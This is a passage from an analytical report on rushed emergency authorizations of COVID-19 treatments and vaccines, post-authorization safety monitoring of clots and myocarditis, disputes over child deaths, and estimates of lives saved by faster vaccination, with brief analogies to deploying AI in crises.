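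### Convalescent plasma

Plasma, the liquid part of blood, contains antibodies against an infection if the donor has recovered from it. Doctors had used such plasma against other diseases for a century, with uncertain benefit. By August 2020 tens of thousands of Americans had received it for COVID-19 through a programme led by the Mayo Clinic. Senior scientists at the National Institutes of Health reportedly urged the FDA to wait for better data. On 22 August Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccines and treatments until after the election. The agency authorized plasma the next day, on the eve of the Republican National Convention.

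The threshold was again low. The Mayo programme had treated everyone who enrolled, so its researchers could only compare some recipients with others. Among patients who received plasma rich in antibodies, 8.9 percent died within a week, compared with 13.7 percent of those whose plasma contained few. That is a death rate about 35 percent lower, but only about 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients. At a press conference with Trump, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 out of every 100 people with COVID-19. He had presented a relative difference as an absolute one, which exaggerated the apparent benefit about sevenfold. He had also treated a comparison between two kinds of plasma as one between plasma and no plasma. Hahn admitted the first error the following day.

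RECOVERY was already testing plasma at the time. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reported on 11,558 patients. Within 28 days, 1,399 of the 5,795 patients in the plasma group and 1,408 of the 5,763 on usual care had died, or 24 percent of each group. The ratio of the death rates was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.07. Weak plasma probably doesn't explain the result, because the trial required a higher antibody level than the FDA's threshold for antibody-rich plasma. However, patients had typically been ill for nine days, so the trial could not rule out a benefit from much earlier treatment.

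In ten smaller randomized trials before RECOVERY, with a total of 1,495 patients and 218 deaths, the death rate was 23 percent lower with plasma, although the difference could have been due to chance. When Abani and colleagues added RECOVERY's data, the difference shrank to 2 percent. A regulator who had waited for those ten trials but not for RECOVERY might still have made the wrong decision.

The FDA narrowed the authorization in stages rather than reversing it outright. In February 2021 it limited the authorization to plasma with high antibody levels for patients early in their illness or with impaired immunity. At the end of 2021 it restricted use further, to people with weakened immune systems.

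### Russian and Chinese vaccines before phase 3 results

On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first COVID-19 vaccine. Its makers named it Sputnik V after the first satellite, and national prestige was plainly part of the motive. China had little COVID-19 at home by then, and its officials spoke of protecting people whose work exposed them to infection from abroad. In June the Chinese military had approved a vaccine from the company CanSino for its own use. In July the government began offering vaccines from Sinopharm and Sinovac to groups such as health workers and border staff. Sinopharm said in November that nearly a million people had taken its vaccines.

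None of these vaccines had phase 3 results. Russia's regulator relied on early trials with 76 volunteers, all of whom received the vaccine. If none of them had suffered a particular serious harm, its true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 25. The state institute that developed Sputnik V belonged to the same health ministry that registered it, so the review was hardly independent. The Chinese companies' early trials had more volunteers but mainly measured antibodies and short-term side effects.

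The later evidence was mostly favourable. An interim analysis of Sputnik V's phase 3 trial, published in February 2021, put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6 percent, based on 16 illnesses among 14,964 vaccinated people and 62 among 4,902 who received a placebo. Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published figures and asked for the underlying data, but did not get it. Efficacy was about 73 and 78 percent for Sinopharm's two vaccines and about 57 percent for CanSino's. Results for Sinovac's vaccine ranged from about 51 percent among Brazilian health workers, barely above the FDA's minimum, to over 83 percent in Turkey.

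Neither government had to reverse its decision. But both had risked other people's health, and the vaccines' success does not show that a good outcome was likely when the injections began. If one of the vaccines had made later infections worse, people in high-risk jobs would have been among the first to suffer. Haste may also have reduced trust in Russia abroad. The European Union's regulator and the World Health Organization began to assess Sputnik V, but neither had approved it when the global emergency ended in May 2023.

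### What set the December 2020 vaccines apart

| Case | Kind of compressed review | Evidence at the time | Later evidence | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Overlapped steps, with an early commitment to mass use | Field trials with thousands of volunteers | No pandemic; about ten extra Guillain-Barré cases per million | Halt after about ten weeks |
| Antibody tests, 2020 | Skipped review | Manufacturers' own checks | Unreliable tests on sale | Stricter rules after 7 weeks, individual review after 18 |
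| Hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | Lowered threshold | Laboratory work and small studies | No fewer deaths (ratio 1.09) | Revocation after 11 weeks |
| Convalescent plasma, 2020 | Lowered threshold | Comparison among treated patients only | No fewer deaths (ratio 1.00) | Narrower use after five months |
| Russian and Chinese vaccines, 2020 | Lowered threshold, with little independence in Russia | Early trials | Efficacy from about 51 to 92 percent | None |

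The clearest difference is that the FDA had results from two very large randomized trials before it authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines, but nothing comparable for hydroxychloroquine or plasma. Emer Cooke, who led the European Union's medicines regulator, told the National Academies workshop that emergency routes in Europe had also worked better for vaccines than for treatments, mainly because the vaccine trials were better. Waiting for such trials can be harmful. If hydroxychloroquine had worked, patients would have died without it during the ten weeks that RECOVERY needed to show it. But ten weeks is short compared with the years a drug trial often takes, which suggests that a government in a hurry can gain more from organising a good test than from doing without one.

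Public advisory meetings are a weaker safeguard than they may seem. The FDA took each vaccine to an advisory committee, but not hydroxychloroquine or plasma. Peter Marks of the FDA told the workshop that such openness protects the agency from interference. In June 1976, however, at a meeting in Bethesda attended by some 200 people, including critics and reporters, Sabin argued for holding the vaccine back. The advisers still endorsed mass vaccination. State officials had told them that plans were too far advanced to change. Public debate probably does more good before the government has committed itself.

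A published standard can help prevent bad emergency decisions. The FDA had one for the COVID-19 vaccines by October 2020, but for hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma it had only the statute's "may be effective" criterion. In 1976 the swine flu vaccine had to meet ordinary FDA standards, but nobody had set a threshold for the threat, such as a number of new outbreaks that would trigger vaccination. Similarly, a government might prepare an AI model for use in hospitals or power grids during a crisis and then switch it on because it was ready, without having said in advance how bad the emergency must be or which tests the model must pass.

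Hydroxychloroquine and plasma also differed from the vaccines in who applied for authorization. The health department, which includes the FDA, applied for both, so the government was in effect applying to itself. No company was risking its reputation if the treatment failed, as the vaccine makers were.

These features tended to occur together, so five cases cannot show which mattered most. Political pressure does not distinguish the failures from the successes, because the White House also pressed the FDA over the vaccines.

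### Failures attract more study than successes

Case histories cannot show how often emergency decisions go wrong. By October 2021 the FDA's device centre alone had authorized 1,749 products for COVID-19, some under shared EUAs. People remember hydroxychloroquine and plasma, a tiny fraction of the products authorized, because they failed. The others did not necessarily all succeed. Most never went through a trial like RECOVERY, so a useless mask or a mediocre test could easily have escaped notice. Health policy experts regard the EUAs of the 2009 flu pandemic as a success, according to FDLI, but researchers have studied those decisions much less than the 1976 campaign.

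The cases also leave out the harm caused by caution. Doctors can identify a patient who develops Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu injection, but usually nobody can tell which patients a good treatment would have saved if it had arrived a month earlier. Those deaths therefore rarely appear in case histories, and a collection of failures will make haste look worse than it is. In 1978, according to FDLI, Neustadt and Fineberg feared that officials would remember swine flu as a simple overreaction and respond too slowly to the next warning.

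## Safety monitoring after authorization

Like the swine flu vaccine of 1976, the COVID-19 vaccines could cause harms too rare for their trials to detect. Within six months of the first public injections, officials had found two such harms: a clotting disorder after the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) vaccine and heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines.

### Reports, expected cases and health records

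Anyone can report an illness after vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the CDC run. Under the EUAs, people who gave COVID-19 vaccines had to report every death and serious illness that followed, whether or not they suspected the vaccine. The CDC also sent health questions to volunteers' phones through a tool called v-safe.

VAERS can flag possible safety problems quickly, but it can rarely show whether a vaccine caused an illness. Many cases go unreported, publicity prompts additional reports, and some diagnoses are wrong. The system also does not count how many people received the vaccine or follow an unvaccinated group for comparison.

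Researchers can test a suspicion that a vaccine causes an illness by comparing observed cases with expected cases. The expected number is the number of people vaccinated, multiplied by the illness's usual yearly rate and by the fraction of a year under observation. If an illness normally affects 2 in 100,000 people a year, about 4 of 10 million vaccinated people should develop it in any one week. Ten or more cases in the week after vaccination would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Incomplete reporting hides some cases, so an excess that appears anyway deserves attention. But the comparison can mislead if the usual rate has changed or if doctors have begun to look harder for the illness.

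Linked health records provide stronger evidence. The Vaccine Safety Datalink combines vaccination and medical records from several American health care organizations, so researchers know who received which vaccine, when, and who later fell ill. They can compare people in the three weeks after a dose with similar people who had the same vaccine three to six weeks earlier. Because both groups chose vaccination, this comparison avoids many of the differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but it can miss harms that begin late. The records also cover only part of the population. For a harm that affects 4 people per million, records of half a million doses would contain about two cases.

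### Clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The FDA authorized the Janssen vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, 45 days later, the FDA and the CDC recommended that doctors pause its use after receiving six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain. The patients also had low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. This combination, called thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), is so unusual that six cases were enough to justify the pause. European doctors had just described similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses related technology.

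*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors at the two agencies had confirmed 15 cases among 7.98 million doses by 21 April. All 15 patients were women, 13 of them under 50. Symptoms began 6 to 15 days after the injection, and three patients had died. Doctors also learned from the warning not to give these patients heparin, a common drug for clots.

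The CDC's outside advisers then compared the risk of clots with the vaccine's protection against COVID-19. The CDC expected that resuming vaccination for all adults at half the earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months and cause 26 cases of TTS. The balance was much closer for women aged 18 to 49. In that group, a million doses would prevent an estimated 297 hospitalizations and six deaths in a month but cause seven cases of TTS. If one in five of those cases was fatal, as among the first 15, one or two women would die of TTS for every six COVID-19 deaths prevented.

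On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about clots. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reported 54 clotting cases and eight deaths among 14.1 million doses by the end of August, or 3.8 cases per million.

| Age | TTS cases per million doses, women | TTS cases per million doses, men |
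|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 30–39 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| 40–49 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 50–64 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 65 and over | 1.8 | 0 |

Men were also at risk, which the first reports had not shown. Fifteen of the 54 patients received the vaccine after the pause ended, and three of those 15 died. The warning did not lower the proportion of patients who died, probably because severe clots in the brain progress quickly.

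On 16 December 2021 the advisers voted 15 to 0 to recommend the mRNA vaccines over Janssen's. The estimated risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) in women under 50 had risen only from 7 to 8 cases per million since April. But in April doses were scarce, and the CDC had compared the Janssen vaccine with no vaccine. By December almost anyone could have an mRNA vaccine, which prevented more hospitalizations and did not cause TTS. Researchers had also linked Janssen's vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, as they had with the swine flu vaccine. In May 2022 the FDA limited the Janssen vaccine to adults who could not use another one or would otherwise go unvaccinated.

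### Heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines

Myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, was harder to recognise as a side effect because viruses also cause it. Israel vaccinated early and has a universal health system, which made the pattern easier to see. *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine-Associated Myocarditis* reports that by the end of May 2021 Israel's health authorities had recorded 142 cases linked to the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine among more than 5 million vaccinated people. Most patients were young men who had just had their second dose.

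US reports of heart inflammation after vaccination began to rise in April 2021. By 11 June, VAERS had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis or inflammation of the heart's lining from about 300 million doses. That is about 4 per million, but the rate among young men was much higher. The rates below come from two medical reviews, *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis* and *Myocarditis Related to COVID-19 and SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination*, and from the CDC's *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Booster Doses Among Adults*.

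| Group | Cases per million, males | Cases per million, females |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 12–17, mRNA vaccines | 56–69 | 8–10 |
| Under 30, second dose | About 40 | 4.2 |
| 30 and over, second dose | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Ages 18–24, Moderna booster | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Ages 18–24, Pfizer-BioNTech booster | 4.1 | Under 1 |

The rate of myocarditis peaked at about 106 per million in older teenage boys, or roughly 1 in 9,400. Researchers in British Columbia used linked records to compare the two mRNA vaccines and found that the odds of myocarditis were 2.78 times as high after Moderna's vaccine as after Pfizer-BioNTech's (95 percent interval, 1.67 to 4.62). According to *Cohort profile*, which describes the province's data, this finding supported advice to prefer the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for younger people.

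American officials continued to recommend both mRNA vaccines and added a warning about myocarditis to their labels in 2021. The CDC estimated in December 2021 that fully vaccinating a million men aged 18 to 49 would prevent about 3,050 hospitalizations over six months, compared with 13 expected cases of myocarditis. These figures strongly favour vaccination for the group as a whole, but they are less informative about 18-year-old men, who had a higher risk of myocarditis than the group's average and a lower risk from COVID-19.

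It took longer to establish whether the myocarditis was usually serious. For 18 months, French researchers followed all 4,635 people aged 12 to 49 who went to hospital with myocarditis between December 2020 and June 2022. *Long-term Prognosis of Patients with Myocarditis Attributed to COVID-19 mRNA vaccination* (2024) reports how many died, returned to hospital with heart inflammation or had another cardiovascular event. At least one of these happened to 32 of the 558 patients who had fallen ill within a week of vaccination (5.7 percent), 36 of the 298 who had recently had COVID-19 (12.1 percent) and 497 of the 3,779 others (13.2 percent). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the rate was 45 percent lower in the vaccine group than among the 3,779 others.

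Myocarditis caused by the vaccine probably was milder than myocarditis from most other causes. But doctors who knew about the side effect may also have admitted vaccinated patients with mild chest pain whom they would otherwise have sent home, which would make the vaccine cases look milder as a group. The study compared people who already had myocarditis, so it could not show how often vaccination caused it.

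*Cardiac manifestations and outcomes of COVID-19 vaccine-associated myocarditis in the young* (Jain, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) covers 333 patients with the condition, aged 30 or under, from 38 hospitals in the United States. Most were teenage boys, and 80 percent had a mild initial illness. After a median of about six months, none had died of heart disease or needed a transplant. But initial heart scans showed an abnormality that indicates injury to the heart muscle in 82 percent of patients, and it persisted in 60 percent at follow-up. Nobody yet knows whether the abnormality will cause problems decades later.

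Patients and doctors did not always agree about recovery from myocarditis. *Surveillance and follow up outcomes of myocarditis after mRNA COVID-19 vaccination*, an Australian paper, describes a CDC follow-up of about 500 people aged 12 to 29. Doctors considered roughly four in five of them recovered after three months, but half the patients still reported symptoms at three to six months.

Even with no deaths among 333 patients, the true death rate could be as high as about 0.9 percent. A study that finds its patients through clinics can also miss someone who dies at home before seeing a doctor. South Korean researchers identified 21 deaths from vaccine-related myocarditis among 44 million vaccinated people, so fatal cases were possible but extremely rare.

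### The dispute over child deaths

On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, CBER, sent its staff a memo titled *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*. He wrote that career staff had found that at least 10 children died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. He added that the true number was certainly higher. He did not give the children's ages or any other data, as CBS News noted in *FDA official, without providing data, claims link between COVID-19 vaccines and pediatric deaths*.

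Prasad used the finding to justify stricter rules for approving vaccines. Twelve former FDA commissioners publicly objected, pointing out that agency staff had reviewed earlier death reports and drawn different conclusions. Other experts told FactCheck.org (*Unpacking the FDA's Black Friday Vaccine Memo*) that deaths from the vaccine were conceivable but that they could not judge the claim without case details.

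The staff's own review, dated 5 December 2025, gave a lower count. The newsletter Inside Medicine first reported its conclusion. The full text became public on 11 May 2026, when Senator Ron Johnson, the Republican chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, attached it to a letter (Johnson, 2026).

The staff examined all 96 VAERS reports, as of August 2025, of American children who died after a COVID-19 vaccination. They discussed each case as a group, with advice from a pediatric cardiologist on the cardiac cases, and sorted the deaths into World Health Organization categories.

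| Category | Meaning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Nothing else can explain the event | 0 |
| Probable | Another cause is unlikely | 2 |
| Possible | Another cause could also explain it | 5 |
| Unlikely | The timing fits poorly and other causes are plausible | 62 |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information | 27 |

The seven children in the probable and possible categories were 7 to 16 years old and had received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in 2021 or 2022. All died of heart conditions, including myocarditis in five cases, and all had autopsies.

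One case shows how hard it was to judge whether a vaccine had caused a death. A 16-year-old boy died four days after his second dose, and the autopsy report attributed his death to the vaccine. CDC pathologists found inflammation in his heart, but they also found genetic traces of parvovirus B19, which can cause myocarditis but can also persist harmlessly in the heart. The boy also had an abnormal coronary artery, which doctors have linked to sudden death. Pathologists argued over the case in a medical journal, and FDA staff classed the vaccine as a possible cause.

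The memo and some of its critics both went further than this evidence allows. Prasad counted possible cases as deaths the vaccine had caused, although another cause may be equally likely for a death in that category. The trade publication BioSpace said the absence of "certain" cases starkly contradicted his claim. But the staff explained that such reviews rarely classify anything as certain, and one of the criteria is a plausible response to stopping the drug, which is hard to apply to a death after an injection. The two probable cases are evidence that the vaccine may have killed children. The total could also be higher than seven, because some deaths may have gone unreported and 27 reports contained too little information to judge.

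Johnson (2026) wrote in a second letter, dated 16 June, that staff had at first classed 10 deaths as probable or possible but had moved three of them to the unlikely or unassessable categories by 5 December. He added that the reason for the change was still unclear. Seven deaths would still be far fewer than the roughly 2,000 COVID-19 deaths the CDC has counted among American children. The staff declined to calculate a rate because VAERS data are too incomplete.

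They did conclude that the myocarditis deaths were "new safety information" under federal law. In an email of 5 December, an FDA official recommended adding "myocarditis with fatal outcomes" to the labels of all mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, and planned to present the proposal at a meeting on 11 December. In June, Johnson was still asking whether the meeting had taken place and whether anyone had agreed to the change. The recommendation had support on both sides of the dispute, including from Jake Scott, a physician who accused Prasad in CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal* of misrepresenting the review.

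A later FDA memo from February 2026 examined 88 deaths among young adults and classified three as possibly related to an mRNA vaccine. The three were women aged 19 to 21 who developed myocarditis after their second dose, according to KFIZ's *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (2026).

### Senator Johnson's charge of suppression

Johnson accuses health officials in the Biden administration of deliberately ignoring signs of harm. His most specific evidence concerns how the FDA searched VAERS. Analysts compared the share of one vaccine's reports that mentioned an illness with the share for other vaccines. If 1 percent of reports about a new vaccine mentioned a heart problem, compared with 0.2 percent for older vaccines, the ratio would be 5, which would attract attention. But if the comparison group also included an equal number of reports about a second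 new vaccine with the same problem, the group's share would rise to 0.6 percent and the ratio would fall to about 1.7. Statisticians call this masking, and it was a real risk in 2021, when VAERS was receiving a very large number of reports about COVID-19 vaccines.

On 1 March 2021, according to Johnson, the FDA data expert Ana Szarfman warned Peter Marks, then head of the vaccine centre, and other officials about masking. Later that month she shared an analysis using a newer method, which produced more than 20 statistical signals that the old method had missed, including signals for sudden cardiac death and Bell's palsy. Johnson's investigators found that senior officials were worried about anti-vaccine rhetoric, told her to stop, and kept the old method.

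If this account is right, the officials made a poor decision, since they could have run both methods and checked the results. Even so, some of the signals may not have been real harms. One was pulmonary infarction, lung damage that usually results from a clot. The FDA staff's review cites several large studies that found no link between the mRNA vaccines and clots in the lungs. The same agencies halted the Janssen vaccine six weeks after Szarfman's warning, which does not fit a general policy of hiding harm. But that vaccine was easier to replace than the mRNA vaccines, on which the campaign depended.

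Johnson's other argument, that the number of VAERS reports should have been enough to raise the alarm, is much weaker. By March 2026 the system held reports of 39,077 deaths worldwide after COVID-19 vaccination, almost a quarter of which occurred within two days of the injection. In an ordinary year about 9 in 1,000 Americans die, so if 200 million people received a harmless injection, roughly 10,000 would die within two days by coincidence. Doctors are also more likely to report a death that comes soon after vaccination. Johnson is right that VAERS misses many cases, but the study he cites for a reporting rate below 1 percent dates from 2010, long before the EUAs made reporting compulsory.

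His criticism is partly persuasive on myocarditis. Officials discussed the condition publicly from June 2021, and a presentation to the CDC's advisers that November mentioned deaths that might involve it. In December the advisers heard that there were no confirmed deaths from myocarditis after mRNA vaccination. That can be consistent with the later review, because "confirmed" is a stricter standard than "possible" or "probable". But the FDA did not complete a structured review of every reported child death until more than four years after children began receiving the vaccine, even though several of the most informative autopsies dated from 2021. An earlier review might have given parents a clearer warning when many more of them were deciding whether to vaccinate their children.

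Johnson's inquiry has a political purpose, as did the Democratic inquiry into the Trump White House, but the documents he has released are useful evidence. He has also questioned whether officials under the current health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., stalled some of the reviews.

### The loss of the placebo groups

Vaccinating the placebo groups ended the trials' randomized comparison. This made little difference for the rarest harms, because the trials were too small to reveal them however long they lasted.

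The placebo groups would have been much more useful for common illnesses that develop slowly. If 1 percent of unvaccinated people developed some chronic condition within two years and a vaccine raised this to 1.3 percent, researchers running a trial with 20,000 people in each group would expect 200 cases with the placebo and 260 with the vaccine. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. In ordinary health records, it could easily arise because people who choose vaccination differ from those who don't. They may be healthier, or they may visit doctors more often and so receive more diagnoses. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

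The companies could have vaccinated the placebo groups and still kept part of the comparison by giving everyone a second round of injections. The placebo group would have received the vaccine and the vaccine group a placebo, without anyone being told which they were getting. Researchers could then have compared people vaccinated early with those vaccinated late. That would have shown more reliably how fast protection faded, though it could not have replaced an unvaccinated group for detecting late harms.

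### Why the monitoring worked

Monitoring found the clots and the myocarditis quickly, in part because vaccine doses are easy to count. Clinics recorded the product and date of each injection, so researchers could calculate rates, distinguish Moderna's vaccine from Pfizer-BioNTech's, and see that the clotting disorder TTS began one to two weeks after the injection. People who collect reports of AI incidents usually lack this kind of record.

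Doctors could also diagnose both conditions with standard tests. Brain scans and platelet counts identify TTS, while blood tests and heart scans help identify myocarditis. Monitoring is much less reliable for vague or common problems. The 96 child deaths included several suicides and sudden infant deaths, which also occur without vaccination, and no test could show whether the vaccine had contributed to any of them.

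Comparisons with other vaccines and with expected case counts made the evidence convincing. Officials had no reports of brain clots with low platelets after the mRNA vaccines, although Americans had received far more doses of those than of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. For myocarditis, one study of 12- to 15-year-olds found 19 times the expected number of cases in the eight weeks after mRNA vaccination. Even a large error in the expected number could not explain that excess. If a vaccine had increased a common heart condition by a tenth, the same systems might have missed it, though it would have harmed many more people.

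Detection was valuable largely because the government could act on it. It could stop giving the Janssen vaccine within a day because clinics had to administer each dose and two other vaccines were available. Even so, 39 of the 54 people with TTS had received their injection before the pause. Monitoring could protect people who had not yet been vaccinated, but those who already had could only be warned about the symptoms and treated.

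## Estimates of lives saved and the cost of waiting

Researchers estimate how many deaths the COVID-19 vaccines averted by comparing what happened with a model of the pandemic without vaccines. These estimates cover the vaccines' total effect, not just the benefit of having them sooner, though people often cite them as proof of what speed achieved in 2020. Vaccines that arrived a few months later would still have saved many lives, and only part of their early arrival came from government money or a shorter review.

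### A model of 2021 without vaccines

The best-known estimate comes from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), which modelled 185 countries and territories, excluding China. The model divides each population by age and tracks people as they catch the virus, recover or die, and gradually lose immunity. The researchers adjusted the transmission rate over time until the modelled deaths matched recorded deaths. They then reran the model with the same transmission rates but no vaccines, and counted the additional deaths.

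"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" estimated from officially reported COVID-19 deaths that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. Because many countries register deaths poorly, the study also used excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring. That raised the estimate to 19.8 million, out of 31.4 million deaths that would have occurred without vaccines. Direct protection of vaccinated people accounted for about 79 percent of these averted deaths, and slower spread and less crowded hospitals accounted for most of the rest.

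The statistical interval around the larger estimate is narrow, from 19.1 to 20.4 million, because it leaves out the greatest uncertainty, which is how people would have behaved without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that they would have mixed just as they did in 2021, when many countries reopened because of the vaccines. On that assumption, about 38 million people, or 0.6 percent of the 6.35 billion in the model, would have died between the start of the pandemic and December 2021. For that many to die, everyone would have had to catch the virus by then if it killed 0.6 percent of those it infected, or half of them if it killed 1.2 percent.

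With deaths at almost three times their actual rate, many people would have stayed at home and governments would probably have closed schools and businesses again. The researchers acknowledged this but did not adjust for it, because they could not predict the response. Fewer people would then have died than in their model, but with serious social and economic harm. Part of the vaccines' benefit was therefore a return to normal life, which a count of deaths leaves out.

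The effect also varied greatly by region. *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines* made a similar comparison for the first months of vaccination in four regions. The estimated reduction in deaths was 51 percent in São Paulo, 16 percent in Lombardy, 10 percent in British Columbia and 1 percent in London. The regions differed in vaccine timing, circulating variants and restrictions.

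### Why another estimate is eight times lower

In July 2025 John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, and three colleagues published a much lower estimate in *JAMA Health Forum*. They concluded that the vaccines had saved about 2.5 million lives from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, or one life for every 5,400 doses, according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*. People aged 60 or over accounted for 90 percent of the lives saved, and people under 30 for about 2,000 lives, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The disagreement is wider than the totals suggest, because this estimate covers four years of vaccination and the higher one covers only the first.

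The number of deaths that vaccines avert directly is roughly the number of people vaccinated, multiplied by their chance of infection without the vaccine, the chance that an infection kills them, and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. Doubling each of the last three values makes the estimate eight times as high, which is about the ratio of 19.8 million to 2.5 million. Ioannidis told the trade magazine that EATG used as its source that earlier researchers had overestimated effectiveness, paid too little attention to how fast it faded, and used less credible fatality rates. When Watson and colleagues tested a higher fatality rate, their estimate rose.

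Excess deaths limit how far his objection to the fatality rates can go. About 18 million had already occurred by December 2021 in the countries that Watson and colleagues studied, or 0.28 percent of the population. If the virus caused them all and few people had caught it twice, it must have killed at least that share of the people it infected. But for many poor countries, the excess deaths are estimates from a model by *The Economist*. Watson and colleagues' own model could not reproduce the recent death tolls in Iraq and Sudan because it ran out of people left to infect, which suggests that some of the inputs were wrong.

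Other global estimates also tend to be lower than Watson's. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) cites one of 4.1 million, based on reported cases and a statistical regression. The paper argues that most of the other models miss the effect of vaccines on transmission, and that reported figures miss many deaths. Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither resolves the uncertainty about how people would have behaved without vaccines. The true number is probably several million, and the evidence does not support much more precision.

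### The benefit of having vaccines sooner

*Impact of the 100 Days Mission for Vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa et al., 2024) estimates that 8.33 million fewer people would have died worldwide by the end of 2021 if vaccines had been ready in April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The real vaccines came about seven and a half months later than in this scenario, so by this estimate each month of delay added a little over a million deaths on average.

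Watson co-wrote the study, so it may share the generous assumptions of his earlier work. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development and promotes the 100-day goal, commissioned the research, according to its *The 100 Days Mission*. Even so, the estimated number of lives saved by moving more than seven months faster is less than half the 19.8 million that Watson's team credited to the vaccines in their first year.

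### A one-month delay in the United States

Estimating the deaths from a month's delay in vaccination from vaccine efficacy alone gives too high a figure for the United States in the winter of 2020 to 2021. About 3,100 Americans a day died of COVID-19 in January 2021, or some 96,000 over the month, and multiplying that by the vaccines' 95 percent efficacy gives about 90,000. But clinics had given only about 31 million doses by the end of January, and many of the people who died that month had caught the virus before a December injection could have protected them.

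A better method is to assume the whole vaccination campaign ran a month later. Suppose that in a given month vaccines prevented a share c of the deaths that would have occurred without them, and D people still died. Without vaccines, D / (1 − c) people would have died. If the delay lowers the share to c′, its level a month earlier, the additional deaths are (c − c′) × D / (1 − c).

| Month, 2021 | Deaths a day | Share prevented, actual schedule | Share prevented, one month late | Additional deaths |
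|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| February | 2,400 | 5% | 0% | 3,500 |
| March | 1,200 | 25% | 5% | 9,900 |
| April | 800 | 50% | 25% | 12,000 |
| May | 600 | 65% | 50% | 8,000 |
| June | 300 | 70% | 65% | 1,500 |

The total is about 35,000 additional deaths. The daily deaths are rounded national counts, but the shares are assumptions. They are based on two weeks for an injection to work and three more between a fatal infection and death, so each month's deaths depend on who had been vaccinated about five weeks earlier. The shares also rise faster than the number of doses (about 75 million by the end of February and 150 million by the end of March) because older people suffered most of the deaths and were among the first vaccinated.

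The calculation assumes that clinics would have vaccinated people at the same pace and in the same order, only later. But factories were already running, so if only authorization had been delayed, doses would have accumulated in storage and clinics could have used them to catch up. If they had caught up in time to prevent the deaths in the table from April onwards, the total would fall to about 13,000.

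The estimate also assumes that the virus would have spread at the same rate. If a fifth of the benefit came from slower spread and less crowded hospitals, as in Watson and colleagues' global model, the total would rise to about 44,000 deaths. People might also have stayed cautious for longer while they waited for vaccines, which would lower the total. A plausible range is therefore roughly 13,000 to 44,000 deaths, far more than the known deaths from the vaccines' side effects.

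By the same method, starting the whole campaign a month earlier would have saved about 41,000 lives. An earlier FDA decision could not have achieved that by itself because too few doses were in stock.

### What faster factories were worth

Economists have estimated the value of a faster vaccine from the pandemic's monthly cost. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) started from the International Monetary Fund's estimate of $500 billion a month in lost global output. They doubled it to account for deaths, illness and lost schooling, and considered the result conservative. By that estimate, a vaccine that ended the pandemic a month sooner would be worth up to $1 trillion.

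"Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply" (2021) estimated that factories able to make 3 billion vaccine courses a year were worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course of yearly capacity. Manufacturers were charging between $6 and $40 a course. Each additional billion courses of capacity was worth less than the one before, because the most vulnerable people would already have been vaccinated. The first billion was worth $10.5 trillion, the third added $2.4 trillion and the fifth added $0.9 trillion.

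*Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) used the same model to value at-risk manufacturing. If companies had waited for trial results and then taken three months to build their factories, the vaccines would have been worth $15.8 trillion. Building during the trials raised that to $18.8 trillion. The $3 trillion difference is the expected gain from ending a $1-trillion-a-month crisis three months sooner, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed monthly harm.

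Companies had little reason to provide this speed themselves. A company that sells a billion courses at $40 earns $40 billion whether it delivers them in a month or a year, but delivering them in a month takes twelve times the capacity. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) concluded that governments wanting vaccines quickly should pay for factories directly and bear most of the risk of failure. Operation Warp Speed did this for most of its suppliers.

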